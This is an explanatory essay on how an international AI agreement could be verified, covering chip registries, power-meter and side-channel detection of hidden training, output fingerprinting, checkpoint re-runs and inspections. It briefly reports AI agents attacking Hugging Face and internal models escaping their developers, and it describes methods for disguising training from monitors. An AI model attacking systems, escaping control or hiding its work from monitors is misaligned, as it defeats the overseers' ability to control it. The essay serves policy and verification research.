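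The MIRI draft was eight months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and the two governments agreed to none of its limits. This was a small test of the draft, because the incident was far milder than the crisis MIRI has in mind. MIRI had also never expected governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It suggests they start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication between senior officials. The incident channel resembles that second step, although there is no evidence that the negotiators got it from the draft.

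## Studies of how to verify an AI agreement

The limits in the MIRI draft would have little effect unless inspectors could find the world's AI chips and check what their owners do with them. For this, Scher and colleagues rely on earlier studies. The two most detailed, both from July 2025, are *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at RAND, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. More papers followed in 2026, and a few report measurements on real chips.

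### What inspectors would have to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a model came from the training run its developer declared, and that it has the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test. They must also make sure that known data centres are not doing undeclared work and that there are no hidden ones. A government that meant to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors did worst, so doing the other three well would not help much.

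The RAND study's methods are designed for work that keeps thousands of top chips busy for months. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the upper limit in the MIRI draft. Inspectors who could detect only work on that scale could not enforce that limit.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) of Harvard laid out the basic plan for verifying an AI agreement in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would log their own activity, and developers would keep records of each training run for inspectors to compare with the logs. Governments would track every chip from the factory so that nobody could stockpile chips in secret.

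### Finding the chips

To set up a chip registry, officials would record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale to a data centre, and the owner would report any resale or loss. Inspectors would then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this could work today for new chips, because these depend on TSMC and just three makers of fast memory. Seven of the eight proposals they compared include a registry. A registry would reveal nothing about anyone's AI models, but it would show rivals how much computing power each company and ministry owns.

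Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of the others and leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which are unusual on a fairly small building. In one trial, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of cooling that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also of limited use, because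 cryptocurrency mines and smelters draw a large, steady load too.

This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could perform the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and the container could do it in four months. Chips run well below full speed in real training, but the 1,000 H100s would still need only weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They conclude that as limits on computation fall, the search for hidden sites will become unworkable before the other parts of verification do.

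### Power meters and network taps

During training, AI chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. A data centre that is answering users' requests has no such regular cycle because the mix of requests keeps changing. A power meter on the cable into the building might therefore reveal secret training without exposing any code or data.

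In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how to find the beat even when it drifts. It drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated or faulty chip can slow the whole run. They adapted a method from sonar that follows a wandering signal. In five-minute samples from a site that claimed to be answering requests, the method detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the samples where the claim was true. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

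They then tried eight ways of hiding the beat, and only one worked. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step as much as possible escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, this method also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent.

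The results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the data-centre power readings. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. The method is probably weaker at a site that has declared one training run and is secretly doing another, because the declared run would explain the beat.

False alarms could also strain an agreement. Kimpson and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 0.1 per cent for a full day's observation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts. At that rate, metering all of them could produce two to nine false alarms a week. By comparison, the test ban network planned in 1958 would have produced two to eight suspicious events a month.

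Sensors closer to the chip give a clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast current probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, though some disguises defeated the probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors that chips already contain to test 152 workloads, including 59 training jobs disguised as something else. Their accuracy was 98.2 per cent overall but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs. With this method, an inspector would also have to trust sensors that the operator controls.

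Testing equipment is becoming easier to get. The company Amodo Design has built a rig that measures the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from this rig, including some taken while short bursts of training were hidden in ordinary service to users.

Inspectors could also tap the cables between chips. The traffic would show in great detail what the chips were doing, but it includes the model itself, so no company would let a foreign inspector read it. There is also no known way to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the work its owner declared, a problem Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

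In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting the tap somewhere easier, on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. Their device would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that passes. Anyone who later sees the data can check that it matches the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the data from the fingerprint. Inspectors could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The device would not stop anyone from training a secret model inside the building, but it should make it very hard to send the model out over the cables. Guards would still have to watch for people carrying out disks. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version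 in a few months.

### Features built into chips

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would interrupt the chip at random moments and log a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer could not predict these moments, so it could not swap in an innocuous model beforehand. An inspector who later examined the chip would have evidence of what it had been training, and the hash itself would reveal nothing about the model.

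Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Each chip would save a hash about once every ten days, and inspectors would need to find only one chip from the banned run. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end, they would have to examine about 232,000 of 10 million chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

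The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the number of chips, and also rises as the limit falls. With the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count and the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same calculation gives about 4,700 inspectors. Fewer would be needed if many of those chips are slower than Shavit assumed, but the staff would still be many times larger than he had in mind.

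Many older chips also lack the security features that the log needs. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish this work from AI training. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can also tamper with it, though Shavit hoped that inspectors would notice the physical damage.

Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run a computation on secret data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think governments could use this fairly quickly. They are less hopeful about adding new features to chips. Chip companies guard their designs closely, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese and American inspectors would each have trouble ruling out a back door in the other country's chips.

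*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that could build on existing products from features that could withstand a determined attacker, which still need research. Under one proposal, chips would start a training run only after several parties had approved it electronically. This would suit the MIRI draft, which requires American and Chinese approval for mid-sized runs. However, there is no prototype, and it is unclear what the chips should do if one party does not answer.

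### Re-running part of a training run

A hash from a chip is useful only if inspectors can connect it to a genuine training record. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals, along with the data used between them. Inspectors could load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one, and compare the results. If the developer invented the record or used different data, the results should not match. Shavit took this idea from earlier work on proving who had trained a model.

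Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat a random sample of segments. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one way to do this for scientific research. The developer first publishes a hash of the checkpoints, which fixes the record. An unpredictable random number generated afterward determines which segments to check. The developer can delete the other checkpoints, which saves much storage.

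As an example of how much inspectors would have to re-run, take a developer who declares a run of 10²⁴ operations and divides the record into 10,000 equal segments. During some of these segments the chips were really training a secret model, and the developer forged the record for that time. Let *q* be the share of forged segments and *k* the number of segments the inspectors re-run, drawing each one independently at random. The chance that all *k* are genuine is (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching the developer is

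*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

| Share forged | Operations hidden | 30 segments re-run | 100 segments re-run | 300 segments re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10²¹ | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10²² | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 5 × 10²² | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10²³ | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors who re-ran 300 segments, 3 per cent of the total, would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who had diverted 1 per cent of the run. That 1 per cent is 10²² operations, the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires oversight. The chance depends on the number of segments re-run and hardly at all on the length of the run, so re-running 300 segments out of a million would give about the same chance. Shorter segments therefore reduce the computation needed for checking, but they require more checkpoints, and one checkpoint of a large model may take terabytes of storage.

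The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a forgery and never casts doubt on a genuine segment. If a good forgery passes a re-run half the time, the chance of detection falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. Researchers have found ways to fool the original version of the method, and Shavit left open the problem of designing a version that is hard to fool and needs little computation.

Genuine segments can also fail. *Hawkeye* (2026), which deals with reproducing a chip's calculations on other hardware, notes that even a correct computation may not match exactly. Computers round numbers off, and different chips may add them in a different order, which can change the result slightly. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. If one genuine segment in a thousand fell outside the tolerance, inspectors who re-ran 300 would wrongly suspect an honest developer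 26 per cent of the time, so they would need a second test before accusing anyone.

A developer could avoid these difficulties by proving mathematically that it carried out the computation correctly, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as too computationally demanding for routine use on large models. *OVIG* instead compares gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model at each step, and allows for normal variation.

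Re-running also exposes the most valuable secrets, because it needs the model, the data and the code. Shavit proposed using a small "trusted cluster" of chips that had no outside connection and that both sides had inspected. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together, and where neither could see the other's data. In a later essay, *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that such tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Baker and colleagues list building a trusted cluster as an open task.

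Even a perfect re-run checks only what the developer put in the record. To find chips used for undeclared work, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with the total the data centre could have done, which they might estimate from its power use.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

People who build a secret data centre or train a secret model know about it, so interviews and whistleblowers could in principle reveal any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the method closest to ready for use, since they are fairly simple and have precedents, but do not know how well they would work. A small, loyal team might keep quiet, and a government could punish anyone who talked. The usefulness of interviews would depend heavily on how well people lied.

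Employees can also give away trade secrets while reporting a violation. Baker and colleagues would therefore keep reports confidential and limit them to a narrow set of subjects.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the boldest case for relying on people, arguing that inspectors who worked beside the staff, questioned them and examined the equipment could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for data centres that inspectors know about, but it does not help with hidden ones. From 2013, inspectors in Syria had the right to go anywhere, yet they found the undeclared bombs only after the government fell.

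Inspectors would have an easier job if governments agreed to switch chips off, because they would not need to know what a training run was for as long as the power stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown of a site as the last resort when other checks leave doubts. A short halt after a crisis might therefore be easier to verify than a permanent limit, though companies would lose far more income from it.

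### How long each method would take

Harack and colleagues give most of the available time estimates. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they expect that cheaters could get around devices and chip features until researchers make substantial progress.

| Method | Time until usable |
|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Relatively little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
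| Meters, taps and other devices outside the chip | Perhaps only several months to design, build and install, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Confidential computing on existing chips | Already available on some leading chips |
| New features in chips | Several years before enough new chips are in use |
| A full system for checking rules on data centres | Not possible today; possible after five years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

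The estimate of several months matters most for a fast agreement, but it covers only the devices, not the unsolved problem of interpreting what they record. Engineers could assemble some of the devices from mature technology, much as the US Army built its mobile chemical plant in six months from a process it already used. Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and time of using network devices on a large scale are still unclear.

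All the estimates also depend on governments wanting the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes "substantial political will" from the start, and Harack and colleagues say that without it most AI computation will remain unverifiable.

Harack and colleagues think governments could already verify a promise to pool resources for a shared project. They think a system for detecting AI emergencies cannot be verified today and may or may not be verifiable in five years. They are most pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons, because no army wants foreigners examining its equipment. The two governments would face this problem if they ever tried to verify the understanding on human control of military decisions that Bessent reported in November 2026.

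### Beside the experts of 1958

Governments on both sides sent the scientists who met in Geneva in 1958, but the RAND and Oxford researchers had no such mandate. The American and Chinese statements of September 2026 contain no technical finding.

Academics from the two countries have come closer. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other Western scientists joined Chinese colleagues, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, in a statement that stressed the need for AI verification. The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board has also written a brief on verification, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. Neither the statement nor the brief is an agreement between government experts on what a given instrument can detect, as the 1958 report was.

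Official experts could discuss model testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Chinese regulators have spent four years registering and testing AI models, and argues that both countries would benefit from sharing their methods. Bessent wants the new dialogue to cover model tests, which would address only one of the four tasks but could give the two sides their first common result. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) acknowledges that joint work has risks. Officials would have to choose subjects that did not help a rival build stronger systems.

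Today's researchers have more data than the seismologists of 1958 had, and they can get more of it cheaply. The seismologists needed more nuclear explosions to test their estimates, but an AI company could start a training run in one of its own data centres and ask an outside team to find it.

On the other hand, the results will go out of date faster, because developers change their training methods every few months. Cheating may also be easier, because an operator can disguise a training run mainly by changing software, whereas a government had to dig an enormous cavity to muffle a nuclear test.

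A dispute like the one over the 1958 figures could arise over numbers such as the 96 per cent detection rate for power meters. If diplomats based a treaty on a simulated result and real data centres then gave a worse one, the side that asked for changes would look as though it wanted to back out, as the Americans looked to the Soviet delegates in 1959. It would be better to publish the bad results before negotiations start.

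### The "Pacing the Frontier" request

On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

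The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask it to slow anything down. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that the tools come first because no company or country wants to slow down alone, and each would need a way to check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

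The core request of 2026 is a single sentence that names no sum of money and no method, whereas Berkner's panel recommended a yearly sum and made specific proposals to the American government in 1959. Officials who wanted to act on the 2026 request could turn to the RAND study's list of open problems, which includes trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, pilot projects with companies and contests to break the proposed systems.

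The signatories' employers could start on some of this without waiting for the government. They own data centres where someone could test a power meter on real training runs, to see whether the results of Kimpson and colleagues also hold outside a simulation.
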